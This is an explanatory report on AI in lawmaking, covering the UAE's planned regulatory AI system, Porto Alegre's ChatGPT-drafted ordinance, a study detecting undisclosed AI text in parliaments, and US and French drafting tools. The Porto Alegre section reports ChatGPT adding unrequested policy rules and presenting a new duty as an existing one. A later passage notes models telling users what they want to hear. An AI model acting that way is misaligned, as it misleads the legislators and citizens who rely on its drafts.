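# The UAE Regulatory Intelligence Office compared with other uses of AI in drafting law

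## What is the UAE Regulatory Intelligence Office, and what has it done so far?

The Regulatory Intelligence Office leads the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government's use of artificial intelligence in federal lawmaking. The UAE Cabinet created the office on 14 April 2025 within its General Secretariat, the staff body that serves the ministers. Its job is to build an AI system that will search the country's laws for gaps and conflicts, propose new legal text, and track the effects of each law once it is in force. The system was still under development in November 2026, so most of the available information about it describes plans.

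AI has entered lawmaking in two other ways. Individual legislators have written bills with chatbots. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) recounts how a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance that the council adopted in 2023. Government departments have also adopted their own drafting tools, and the US Transportation Department plans to have AI draft regulations. The UAE plans to place its AI in a permanent public body, whose mandate and staff would outlast any single bill. Officials call this the first arrangement of its kind in the world.

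### How a policy becomes a law

A law starts as a policy choice. Ministers decide, say, that delivery companies must insure their couriers. Legislative drafting turns that choice into legal text that fits existing law. The drafter has to settle who counts as a courier, whether the labour code already has a term for them, which authority collects the fines, and what happens to contracts that predate the law. Other ministries and specialist lawyers then check the draft for conflicts that the drafter missed. Whoever holds the constitutional power then approves the text. The last stage is review, which checks whether couriers actually have insurance. Governments often neglect this stage, a habit that PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* calls "regulate-and-forget".

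A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to write and analyse text on request. It can help at every stage of making a law except approval. *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) gives the Dubai law firm BSA Law's interpretation of the UAE project, in which AI first compares foreign laws, forecasts effects and produces a rough draft. While the draft circulates, the AI gathers comments from government bodies and sets out the trade-offs between options. Once the law is in force, it checks court cases, enforcement records and public complaints for signs that a provision is failing.

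Rabanos and Spaić note that systematic testing has supported lawyers' impression that AI models are useful and can produce convincing legal text. They also list long-standing concerns: models invent things ("hallucinations"), reproduce human biases while appearing objective, and can't be held responsible for decisions. Invention is more dangerous in a statute than in a memo, because a made-up cross-reference can mislead courts and citizens until someone amends the law.

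The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Article 110 of its constitution, published in English on the government's legal portal as UAE Legislation's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, sets out how federal laws are made. The Cabinet drafts a bill and submits it to the Federal National Council, a consultative assembly, which may pass, amend or reject it. The Cabinet then sends the bill to the President, who forwards it to the Supreme Council, the body of the seven emirates' rulers, for ratification. The President then signs and promulgates the law. The Federal National Council has no veto. If it rejects a bill, or amends it in a way that the President or the Supreme Council will not accept, the President may still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. If an urgent matter arises while the Supreme Council is in recess, the President and the Cabinet can issue a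 decree-law, which has the force of law. The decree-law goes to the Supreme Council within a week for approval or rejection, according to the official summary in UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees*.

An AI system in the Cabinet's secretariat would therefore work on a text before any of the other bodies sees it. By the time the Federal National Council can object, the draft already contains choices about wording and scope.

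### What the Cabinet set up

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, chaired the Cabinet meeting that created the office. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Cabinet approved a system called the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem and an office to lead the system's design, implementation and coordination together with federal and local authorities and private companies. Asma Al Nabouda directs the office.

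The system's foundation is a database. The Cabinet wants it to hold federal and local legislation and to link each law to court rulings, the executive procedures for applying it, and the public services that depend on it. Including local law matters because each emirate legislates on whatever the constitution does not reserve to the federation, and its rules can conflict with federal ones. At present, the Federal Supreme Court can rule on such a conflict when a federal authority challenges the emirate's legislation. A linked database could reveal conflicts without a lawsuit.

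The General Secretariat gave its reasons at a briefing for more than 120 federal and local officials in May 2025. The number of regulations has grown greatly, and some repeat or overlap with others, which makes them very hard to monitor and update, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). These are common complaints about any large body of law, and they make a better case for the database than for automated drafting, since a government could find its duplicate rules and repeal them by hand.

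In June 2026 the UAE created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which took over the work of the national AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the Emirates Data Office (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). The Regulatory Intelligence Office was not one of the bodies absorbed. It will probably have to work closely with the new authority, though, because the legislative system will need a great deal of government data, and the authority manages government data platforms and sets rules for sharing data.

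### The planned cycle

The courier law can show how the system would work from start to finish. If courts kept hearing cases in which injured couriers could not recover their medical costs, the system could flag the gap in the law, because its database connects rulings to legislation. It would also follow new laws abroad in real time and assess their relevance to the UAE, so it might find another country's statute on the same problem.

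The next step is drafting. In a November 2026 speech, Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi, Minister of State and Secretary-General of the Cabinet, said the system would identify gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* that people would set the limits within which the AI drafts. Users could also ask the system which laws apply to a given scenario or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. For example, a reviewer could ask whether "courier" means the same in the draft as in the labour code.

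The system would simulate the law's effects before the government issues it. This is the boldest part of the plan and the least explained. Language models are suited to finding clauses that contradict each other, since that mostly takes reading. But predicting whether compulsory premiums would drive small delivery firms out of business depends on how firms behave, and a model can write a persuasive answer that is wrong. The government's releases don't give a method for the simulation or a procedure for comparing its forecasts with what later happens.

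Once the law is in force, the system would monitor it against metrics set in advance (for couriers, perhaps the share with insurance and the number of claims paid). Officials could respond by issuing guidance on how to apply the law or by making small amendments. The amended law would then go through the same cycle.

At the May 2025 briefing, the General Secretariat listed "immediately enforcing" laws among the system's main elements. Direct connections to government databases would make compliance automatic, which goes well beyond drafting. A mistaken automatic penalty would affect a company the same day, without the checks that a draft law must pass from a reviewer, the Cabinet, the President and the Supreme Council.

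### The white paper and human sign-off

The fullest statement of the plan is a white paper, *The UAE: Shaping the Future of Regulatory Intelligence*, which the government launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The General Secretariat produced it with Presight, an Abu Dhabi data and AI company majority-owned by the technology group G42, and the professional services firm PwC. *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*, an article in Middle East AI News, names four authors, of whom Al Nabouda works for the government, one works for Presight and two work for PwC. Both companies have a commercial interest in the model. PwC advertises its legal technology service on the page where it presents the white paper, and Presight (2026) published the government's press release almost word for word under its own name, so neither the page nor the release is independent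 evidence that the design will work.

The design centres on the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin, a machine-readable copy of the law linked to data on how the law is applied. It is meant to take in legislation, regulation and case law from the whole country. Pinsent Masons reported that it would include the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own commercial rules. In UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the government describes the twin as a live version of the regulatory system that monitors changes, proposes amendments and simulates their impact. The white paper also contains a glossary and a procedure for adding new uses of AI, the "Innovation Loop", which requires evaluation and a pilot before deployment.

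The white paper calls its rule on human sign-off "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop". AI assists legislators but does not replace them, and people make the decision at every critical point from data to law. The government's release does not list those points. The constitution already requires human approval at the end, so the rule would add something only if it covered earlier decisions, for example by requiring a named official to decide which gaps deserve a law, which of several drafts goes forward, and whether to believe a simulation. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, took the white paper to suggest role-based authority, audit trails and kill switches, but this is her inference about the government's intentions. In October 2025, BSA Law had argued that the UAE should require human review at each stage in its rules, keep a record of every approval, and have independent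 overseers audit the models and their data for bias.

Accounts of Al Hammadi's remarks on a Davos panel differ in how firmly she said humans must stay in charge. The government's own account, UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), quotes her as saying, "Responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human." Arab News's *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports her saying that AI can advise while the human stays in command, but adds the words "at this stage". That qualifier may be the reporter's. If it is hers, the rule describes the present arrangement and leaves room for a different one later.

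The white paper also ranks coherence and clarity in legislation above "faster law" among the government's aims. That order is sensible, since enacting laws faster does not remove their contradictions. But it fits poorly with how officials have promoted the project for its speed from the first day.

### Targets and results

The Cabinet announced in April 2025 that the system would speed up the legislative process "by up to 70 percent". A month later, the General Secretariat expected it to shorten the legislative cycle from months to weeks. Both are targets. *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), by the law firm Akin, treated the first as a projection by officials, and Al Hammadi still described it as a goal in November 2026. The government has published no figure for how long a federal law takes now and no measurement of time saved.

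Without a baseline, even the meaning of the 70% figure is uncertain. A law that now needs six months, or about 26 weeks, would take about eight weeks if the system cut the time by 70%, but about fifteen if it raised the speed by 70%. The phrase "months to weeks" fits the first reading better, but it is unclear which stages those weeks include. The Cabinet's announcement covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, and enactment includes steps that depend on the calendars of the Federal National Council and the Supreme Council. The constitution adds a month between publication and entry into force unless the law sets another date. AI could therefore make the Cabinet's share of the work much faster but shorten the whole process only somewhat.

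Al Hammadi told the Davos panel that the UAE had changed 90% of its laws in the previous four years. That overhaul came before the AI system, which the Cabinet described in the same month as still in development, so the figure is not a result of the system. According to Arab News, she presented the overhaul as the reason the government began developing an AI model for drafting.

Al Hammadi gave the most recent update at Dubai Future Week, where she said the government was developing the system and hoped to open it in 2027 to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists, Al Bayan reported on 20 November 2026. She now described it as running on agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself) and added public opinion to the list of data it would link. In January she had mentioned a two-year timetable for a version that other countries could use, which points to early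 2028.

The government has not publicly named any federal law that the system drafted. The closest example in Al Hammadi's November speech was a Cabinet resolution being prepared on the use of self-driving vehicles, but she linked it to road trials under the government's separate programme for testing new technologies, not to AI drafting. Nineteen months after the Cabinet's decision, the project had publicly produced the white paper, its glossary, and a series of briefings and speeches.

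## How have individual legislators used chatbots to write bills?

The UAE government has not yet named a law that its system drafted, but in November 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted an ordinance written mostly by ChatGPT. The ordinance came from ad hoc use of AI, in which a legislator, a staffer or an outside group chooses to use a chatbot without a mandate or procedure from the institution. Few legislatures require anyone to report such use, so most known cases are ones that the users chose to publicise.

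### The water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, wanted to stop the municipal water department (DMAE) from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. He typed a single sentence into ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, asking for a municipal bill, originating with the council rather than the executive, that would prohibit the charge.

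Press accounts give different lengths for this prompt, but the Portuguese text shows that they describe the same one. Jeantet and Savarese's (2023) Associated Press article, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, gives 49 words. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289 characters, and Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives about 250. The Portuguese sentence, in a record on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has 49 words and about 287 characters, or 239 without spaces.

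Within about 15 seconds ChatGPT returned eight articles and a statement of reasons. Two articles covered what Rosário had asked for, and the last set the date of entry into force. The other five were additions:

- The owner must report the theft to DMAE immediately.
- DMAE must replace the meter within 30 days.
- If DMAE misses the deadline, the owner pays no water bills for the period without a meter.
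- DMAE may charge the owner after all if the owner's negligence led to the theft.
- DMAE may issue further rules for applying the law.

Most of these are policy choices. The waiver could cost the water department money, and the negligence exception removes part of the protection Rosário had requested. He noticed the waiver, liked it, and kept it "even though it wasn't mine", Global Voices reported. He said he didn't know where ChatGPT got the 30 days, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

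Rosário copied ChatGPT's output into the council's electronic system on 7 June and, as Jeantet and Savarese wrote, presented it to his colleagues "without making a single change" of his own, although the council's staff did change it. The statement of reasons broke off in mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length limit, and Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting section told him. His office had ChatGPT write a complete one and submitted it on 21 June.

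Two days later the drafting section finished its own revision. ChatGPT had written a free-standing law, but the city already had a 1987 law on water and sewer services. The section turned the eight articles into a new article 20-A of that law, so that people looking up the rules on water services would find the new one there. It also dropped the article on further rules and replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which seems to extend the protection to tenants who pay their own water bills. The wording of the enacted ordinance, Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023), matches this revision, which kept nearly all of ChatGPT's rules.

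The council's legal office reviewed the bill in July. Its opinion, *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), found the bill lawful but noted, citing three court rulings, that the user is normally responsible for a meter because the user has custody of it. The statement of reasons that Rosário filed with the bill, which was ChatGPT's text with a few changes of wording, instead described the meter's security as a responsibility of DMAE that the bill would make it fulfil (*Projeto de Lei Complementar Nº 010/23*, 2023). The city was free to shift the responsibility by law, so the error did not invalidate the ordinance. But the statement presented a new duty as an existing one, and the legal office's opinion did not point out the discrepancy.

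Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) records that the Constitution and Justice Committee voted 7–0 on 22 August that there was no legal obstacle to the bill. Rosário, the committee's vice-president, was one of the seven. The committee and the legal office cite different articles of the city's organic law, 255 and 225, for what looks like the same rule, so one of the numbers is probably an error. The 36-member council approved the bill unanimously in October, and it took effect when the mayor signed it on 23 November.

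Rosário told the Wall Street Journal that his team of six would normally have needed several days to draft such a bill. By his own estimate, then, ChatGPT saved a few days in a process that took 169 days from the first submission.

On 29 November, six days after the ordinance took effect, Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role in a social media post. He told the Associated Press that his colleagues would never have voted on the bill if they had known, and that residents should not have had to risk losing the measure just because ChatGPT wrote it. He also wanted to start a debate, and had picked a dull subject because he expected it to pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence of the draft's quality, since councillors would probably have backed a human-written version too.

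Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, first called the ordinance a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws would follow. By the next day he had changed his mind, though he seemed more resigned than approving. He told the Associated Press that he had read more about the subject and concluded that "unfortunately or fortunately, this is going to be a trend". Other councillors felt that Rosário had deceived them, and one, João Bosco Vaz, called for the council to revoke the law.

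Rosário defended using ChatGPT by saying that councillors often copy laws from other cities and that ChatGPT does much the same. The comparison is fair on originality, but a council that copies another city's ordinance can find out how it worked there, while nobody can trace ChatGPT's 30-day deadline to a place that tried it. People also signed off on the ordinance at every stage, as the UAE promises for its own system, but they didn't know that a chatbot had chosen some of the rules.

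### Legislators who disclosed their use of AI

Early in 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, filed a bill to regulate AI models such as ChatGPT and disclosed in its text that ChatGPT had helped to draft it. The chatbot "got us 70 percent of what we needed", he said, according to Global Voices. He told the Associated Press that he favoured writing bills with ChatGPT as long as everyone knew, and that he wanted such text to carry a watermark. The bill had not come to a vote by the end of November 2023.

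NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) lists three more cases. In 2023 Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, said the same year that ChatGPT had drafted parts of federal legislation for him. Alexander Kolodin, a state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT in 2024 for part of a bill on political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of politicians). Of the four American bills, apparently only Kolodin's became law.

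Legislators in several places tried chatbots early, but these cases are weak evidence of how well the chatbots draft. Finegold's 70% figure is an impression, and a reader of the finished bills cannot tell which sentences came from the AI and which from staff. Porto Alegre's record is more useful because it shows ChatGPT's articles alongside the revised versions.

### Undisclosed AI text in Sweden and the UK

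To detect AI use that legislators don't disclose, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of AI in the language of parliamentary texts. Their paper, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*,ِdescribes one detector for Swedish and one for British English, built by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Edinburgh Napier University.

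For each language, they took 1,400 parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They had an AI model summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points. It also produces human and AI texts on the same subjects, so the topic alone is little help in telling them apart.

The detector gives a weight to every common word and pair of neighbouring words. Each weight starts at (a − h) / (a + h), where a and h are the number of times the word or pair occurs in the AI texts and the human texts. A pair found 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts at (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text "AI" if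 the total is zero or more. Anyone can inspect which words and pairs produced the result, which matters because a false accusation could damage a politician's reputation.

The English detector correctly classified 95% of single paragraphs outside its training data, and the Swedish one 97%. They wrongly flagged 6.2% and 4.3% of the human paragraphs, respectively. Whole documents give the detectors more text to assess. Each detector flagged only one document from the earliest period, 2021 in the UK and the 2021–22 session in Sweden, when nearly all documents must have been human work. Suvanto and colleagues then applied the detectors to everything up to April 2026. When they searched for single AI paragraphs, they ignored those with weak scores to limit false alarms.

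| Swedish session | Whole motion flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | UK year | Whole statement flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% | 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
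| | | | 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |

Nearly one in ten Swedish motions in the latest session seems to contain AI-written text. Delaryd (2026) puts the number at about 300 in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI*, a Swedish summary of the research. A motion is a proposal from members of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, and it changes no law unless the parliament acts on it. The percentages leave out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which made up about half of all motions.

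The UK documents are written statements, which ministers mostly use to report to Parliament. They have even less to do with legislation than motions do, so the British figures are better evidence of how officials write than of how laws get made.

The figures for whole documents are the most reliable. In Sweden, the rise from one motion to 6.5% of motions is far too large for the detector's false alarms to explain. The figures for paragraphs are less certain, because the British rate had already risen from 2.4% to 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Ordinary changes in style or subject can evidently move the rate by a percentage point. The rise may also look steeper than it was, because Suvanto and colleagues trained the detectors on text from recent models, which may make them worse at recognising text from the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

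None of the documents disclosed the use of AI. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model" and read every match. They call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of guidelines, such as the Inter-Parliamentary Union's advice to label AI-assisted documents, but note that none of those guidelines is binding. The study's method can't show whether a member took a policy from a chatbot or had a chatbot polish their own proposal.

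### AI drafts in the US House of Representatives

The US House has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft and check bills, much as the drafting section did in Porto Alegre. Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported in 2026 that congressional staffers and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, which the office then had to repair. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

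The report's best-known claim is that fixing an AI draft takes the lawyers longer than writing the bill from scratch. The claim comes from one person, who had advised the office on AI, but it is plausible. A lawyer starting from scratch can ask what the sponsor wants and then choose the legal means, whereas a lawyer given a draft that looks finished must first find out which of its provisions the sponsor intended. In Porto Alegre, for example, someone would have had to ask Rosário whether he wanted the negligence exception.

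The errors that Dahlkamp's sources described are easy to miss. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a tax bill by $1,000, but a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22% only $220. Another source said that a bill defining "state" as the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned that wrong references to existing statutes would introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

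The office was busy before chatbots arrived. Its head, Warren Burke, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2025), nearly three times as many as members introduced. It now has 78 attorneys, 59% more than in the 116th Congress, which began in 2019. But their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% have served less than ten years. This is a problem if AI drafts contain mistakes that take experience to spot.

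The figures do not yet show a large, sustained rise in requests. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, 5.7% more than the 21,979 it received in the same period of the previous one. Politico cited a 72% rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, for the first 60 days alone. Excluding those days from both totals, requests fell by about 6%. AI could still be adding to the work by making each request take longer. Burke testified that text from outside the office, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. He also predicted more work from AI: "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload".

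Several of Dahlkamp's sources spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to talk to the press. Such interviews are good evidence that AI drafts reach the office and that some contain serious errors. They can't show what share of drafts come from AI, how many hours the repairs take, or whether a hurried junior staffer would have done better. They probably make AI drafts look worse than they are on average, because lawyers are more likely to suspect AI when a draft is bad. One staffer said people who use AI tend not to talk about it, so a good AI draft can easily pass as a person's work.

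In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism for a Claude-generated summary of an amendment. She said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that most staff use AI. Politico found no bill put to a vote in either chamber that had been written entirely by AI.

Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that the office's lawyers cannot use commercial AI products, although members and interest groups can write with AI. A staff group is now evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research. The Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. ChatGPT gave Rosário no such warning when it wrote a separate law on a subject that the city had regulated since 1987.

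## What do governments' own AI drafting tools do?

Most AI tools that governments run themselves have a limited role, like the Comparative Print Suite in the US House. They summarise other people's proposals or search existing law for provisions relevant to a new one. Few produce draft text. The most ambitious plan for AI drafting comes from the US Transportation Department, whose leaders want AI to do most of the work of writing regulations.

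### Summarising amendments in France

Members of the French parliament can propose changes to a bill, called amendments. Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny and colleagues (2026), in *Une feuille de route pour intégrer l’IA au travail parlementaire*, report that the Senate has recently averaged 11,170 amendments a year, up from 4,928 in the 1990s. The government needs a position on each one, so officials have to find the office responsible for it, look up how the government answered similar amendments, and summarise it for the memo that a minister uses in the chamber. They have 24 to 48 hours to circulate a table of positions, according to *Peut-on compter sur l’intelligence artificielle ?*, a set of slides from France's tax administration, DGFiP.

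For example, an amendment from October 2023 replaced "€500" with "€600" in a paragraph of the tax code, "€200" with "€300", and "€800" with "€1,000". A minister needs to know that it would let employers pay employees more tax-free for cycling or car-sharing to work, up to €1,000 a year.

*LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that the French tax administration (DGFiP) built to process amendments. The system used a large language model only to summarise them. Simple keyword rules sent 94% of the roughly 5,400 amendments to the 2024 finance bill to an office in under ten minutes. DGFiP puts the error rate at 5–10%, which would leave staff a few hundred to redirect. A program that looks for near-identical wording found an earlier counterpart for about one amendment in six.

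For the summaries, the team started from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released for others to adapt. They trained it on 15,397 amendments to bills from 2023, each paired with the summary an official had written at the time. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small addition to it of about 50 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model's size.

Ten experienced tax drafters then rated summaries of 30 amendments that were not in the training data, without being told who or what had written each summary. They gave marks from 0 to 10, which the team averaged and converted to a score out of 20.

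| Author of the summary | Average score out of 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 70B, with examples in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 70B, without examples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5 (an older model) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| T5 (an older model) | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The larger LLaMandement model scored within 1.4 points of the officials. DGFiP gives the model's score as 15.8, which would halve the gap. Some of the difference may be chance, because the test covered only 30 amendments and the scores varied widely. But LLaMandement's scores varied more than the officials', so it probably produced more very bad summaries, which should matter more to a minister about to speak than the average does. The test didn't count factual errors separately. It may also have favoured the officials slightly, because the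 raters and their colleagues had written the officials' summaries, and people can recognise their own work.

The general LLaMA 70B model did slightly better than LLaMandement once its prompt included a few good summaries to imitate. LLaMandement's special training therefore improved efficiency more than quality, achieving a similar result with a model less than a fifth of the size. Both models are weak by 2026 standards, and a tool built today would probably score higher.

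How much officials use LLaMandement now is unclear. Its public download page, AgentPublic's *LlaMAndement-13b*, labels it "experimental". The glossary of DGFiP's *Schéma directeur du numérique* (2025), the tax administration's digital plan, still listed it in July 2025 as a tool for AI-assisted summaries of amendments, but that is weak evidence of regular use.

LLaMandement is a tool for the government. Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues found that legislators and their assistants had no official AI tool in April 2026 but were using AI anyway. In a National Assembly survey of more than 500 assistants that February and March, half said they used AI every day and another third at least once a week. The Assembly had adopted a charter on AI use in July 2025, but none of the current and former assistants the researchers spoke to in early 2026 had heard of it.

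Senate staff are testing a model that comes closer to drafting. It compares amendments with a set of drafting rules and suggests changes to the wording. A senator has already decided what the amendment should do, so the model can affect policy much less than ChatGPT could in Porto Alegre.

### Bill summaries in the US Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress, also writes summaries of bills. Aubrey Wilson, a former House committee staffer now at the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, wrote to a House subcommittee in 2026 that the CRS had tested AI for this task for years and still had a backlog of thousands of bills (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

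Wilson blames the standard CRS sets. At a hearing on 6 March 2026, the acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, requested $5.4 million for a platform on which CRS could train models on confidential congressional data. He also said CRS could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson argued no AI system can meet such a standard, so the platform would go unused. She proposed a much smaller fund to let support agencies compare at least two products each, with $100,000 for CRS and $50,000 for the House's legislative counsel.

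CRS has a reason to be stricter than the French tax administration. A French official who reads a summary has the amendment to hand and usually knows the subject, while many people who read a CRS summary will never open the bill. Still, perfection is an odd standard for a task that people also get wrong. The French drafters gave their own office's summaries 16.5 out of 20, and CRS would learn more from a comparison of that sort than from a rule against any error. Readers also lose out when a bill has no summary, which is easy to overlook when there is a backlog.

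### Searching existing law

A drafter who wants to change the law first has to know what it already says. A language model alone is a poor source for this, because it may cite a law that does not exist or miss one that passed last week. *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (Colombo, 2024) describes Legis AI Platform, a prototype meant to solve this problem by storing the law in a knowledge graph, a database that records things and the links between them. Colombo built it as a research project at the Politecnico di Milano, though he reported interest from Italy's Chamber of Deputies.

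In Colombo's graph the things are laws and their articles, and the links include each citation of one law by another. He took the data from Normattiva, Italy's official database of legislation. Someone planning a new law on, say, artificial intelligence would use the prototype like this:

1. The user types a possible title or some keywords.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, turns the words into topics, such as "computer science" and "innovative technologies", and adds related ones in case the request was vague.
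3. A second model converts text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system uses these to find laws in force on the same topics.
4. The system looks up which articles those laws cite most often in their preambles, where Italian laws name their legal basis.
5. The user gets the related laws and the cited articles, with the most frequently cited first.

The language model handles the vocabulary and the graph supplies the laws, so the model cannot invent a citation at the last step. If it picks the wrong topics, however, the right law never appears, and the user cannot tell from the list that it is missing. Ranking by frequency can also push down a law that matters only to this proposal, because such a law may have few earlier citations.

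Colombo planned to test the tool on recent laws by checking whether it would have found the legal bases they cite. He would measure recall, the share of the cited provisions that the tool found, and precision, the share of its suggestions that the law cited. If a law cited five provisions and the tool suggested ten, four of them correct, recall would be 80% and precision 40%. Recall matters more to a drafter, because striking out six irrelevant suggestions takes minutes, while missing a relevant law can leave the new law in conflict with it.

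The prototype also uses the language model to write a report comparing a bill's readability with that of existing laws. Colombo said that this task avoids hallucinations because the model receives all the figures and is not allowed to give recommendations. The model can still misreport a figure it was given, but a reader can check the report against the figures. The UAE's planned digital twin would need a graph like Colombo's and much else, because it is meant to cover more than legislation.

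US officials have proposed using AI to find rules to abolish. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the presentation also had AI drafting the necessary documents for attorneys to edit, and included the line "Writing is automated". The Treasury has since reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents (Ascher 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*).

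Finding surplus rules, like simulating a law's effects, is harder than finding conflicts, because the answer depends on what companies would do without the rule. DOGE had also set out in advance to cut half the rules. Ascher warns that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a model asked to find reasons for repealing a rule will usually find some.

### The US Transportation Department's plan

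ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini write its regulations. Agencies write these binding rules under powers given to them by statute, a process called rulemaking. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, and writing one can take months or years.

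More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a subject and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the document in which an agency tells the public what it intends to do and why. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

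An omission that large is easy to spot, but invented facts are harder to find. Three people said the presenter showed little concern about invented facts because staff would catch the mistakes. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". The House lawyers who repair AI-written bills already know that such work can be slow.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," and explained that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

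The 30-day target is less dramatic than it sounds, because it covers only the work before White House review begins, when the public has yet to see the proposal. But the targets are also more worrying than they sound, because staff may not have time to check the drafts. A first draft written in 20 minutes leaves nearly all of the 30 days for checking, but only if staff aren't handling many other drafts at once. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

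Some staff objected strongly. They told ProPublica that rulemaking takes knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court rulings, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared it to having a high-school intern write the rules. These critics were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, and Horton had left before the plan existed. But the quotations from Zerzan come from meeting notes, and they support the staff's main complaint, that the department's leaders cared more about the number of rules than about their quality.

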